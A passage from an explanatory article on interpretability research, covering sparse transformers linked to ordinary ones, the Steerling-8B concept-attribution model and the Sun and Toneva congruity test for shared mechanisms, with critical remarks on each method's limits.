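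This method makes a different network that is easier to read. An ordinary transformer of the same width could hold the same solution, since its weights can be zero, but nothing in ordinary training pushes them there. The quotation-mark circuit therefore shows one way to do the task, but not necessarily how an ordinary model does it. Small circuits may not be unique either, because the comparison measured only the size of the smallest circuit found, not the number of alternatives.

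Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to connect sparse models to ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention layer and every layer of neurons. They train the sparse model so that hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, give the ordinary model's output. If the translation were exact at every layer, the two models could differ only in how they get from one layer to the next. We could then learn a good deal about the ordinary model from an explanation of the sparse one, but in practice the accuracy of the bridges limits how much.

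### Building the explanation into the model

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, constrain a different part of the network. Their 2026 model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and an extra module just before the output. This module expresses the final vector as a sum of contributions from human-labelled concepts, plus a remainder. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion words and pieces of words with them. The logit of a word y is then

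z_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the remainder. If a logit of 5 consists of 3 from "sport", 1.5 from "statistics" and 0.5 from the remainder, switching off "sport" lowers it by exactly 3.

Steerling-8B was also trained to fill in masked words, which avoids a common problem with ablation. When researchers delete a word from an ordinary model's input, they have to replace it with something that may never have appeared in the model's training. With Steerling-8B, they can use the mask, which appeared throughout training.

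The exactness applies only to the last step. The formula gives the contribution of "sport" but doesn't show how the model used billions of earlier parameters to determine that the text was about sport, and Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. The label can also be incomplete. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The formula would still correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but someone relying on the label would misunderstand the reason for that effect.

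Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary explanations are unstable because two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside. They therefore fix the concepts, the mask and the additive formula in advance, so that every training run produces explanations of the same form. This makes runs easier to compare, but two runs could still attribute the same word to different concepts, or reach the same concepts by different procedures.

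All the figures on the concept module's size and its effect on performance come from the developer. The module accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters. The model scores within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect. To isolate it, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute. They report that it shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount and conclude that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. The exponents alone don't establish this, because a shift of 0.01 in an exponent changes the quantity it governs by a factor of 1.07 over a thousandfold increase in compute, and the gap keeps widening as compute grows further.

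Like the sparse transformers, Steerling-8B is a new network that is easier to interpret in some ways. Studying it supports precise claims about how particular concepts affect its outputs, but not about how an ordinary language model works.

### Comparing networks without naming the mechanism

Deciding whether two networks share a mechanism might be easier than deciding what the mechanism is. In March 2026, Sun and Toneva proposed a test for whether networks share one. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they generate a sample by changing or removing components that aren't part of the circuit for a task. Each change should leave the mechanism intact and so produce another implementation of the same interpretation.

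The test then compares distances. It measures how well a linear map can predict one network's hidden activations from another's, in both directions, so a mere rotation of the activations doesn't count as a difference. In each round, it asks whether a variant of network 1 is closer to another variant of network 1 than to a variant of network 2, and then asks the same with the networks exchanged. If s is the number of times the network's own variant was at least as close in n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

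1 − |s/n − 1|.

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the two networks' variants are indistinguishable, the network's own variant should win about 10 times, and the score is near 1. If it wins 19 times, the score is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose procedures they knew. They designed six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two find duplicates by counting. They wrote each procedure directly into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Variants of the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects degrees of similarity.

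Sun and Toneva then studied the name task in ordinary pretrained models. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches the earlier finding that the families use different circuits. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters came out as equivalent, which suggests that researchers could sometimes study a small model in place of a large one. Two Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, which they can't fully explain.

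The score can also be high when the distances separate the two networks completely, because it adds the two directions together. Suppose network 1's variants are nearly identical, while network 2's are scattered around them in many dimensions. Any two of the scattered variants are then about 1.4 times as far from each other as from network 1's cluster. Network 1's variants are therefore always closer to each other than to network 2's, while network 2's are always farther from each other than from network 1's. Adding the two directions gives an s/n of 1 and a perfect congruity of 1. Reporting them separately would reveal such cases.

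Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect similar activations to equivalent interpretations, but the bounds become loose when an interpretation leaves many details open. A description as broad as "it adds the numbers correctly" has so many possible implementations that similar activations provide little information about it.

Unlike the work on sparse and concept-based models, this test uses ordinary networks as they are. It can indicate whether two networks seem to share a mechanism, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. The earlier ambiguity also remains, because someone must first decide which components are outside the circuit. For the name task, Sun and Toneva used circuits that other researchers had found. On a new task, two equally good searches could mark different components as irrelevant, and the test would then start from different sets of variants. The Clock and Pizza networks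 would be a hard case, because their activations have nearly the same shape and the dispute is about how the networks use them.
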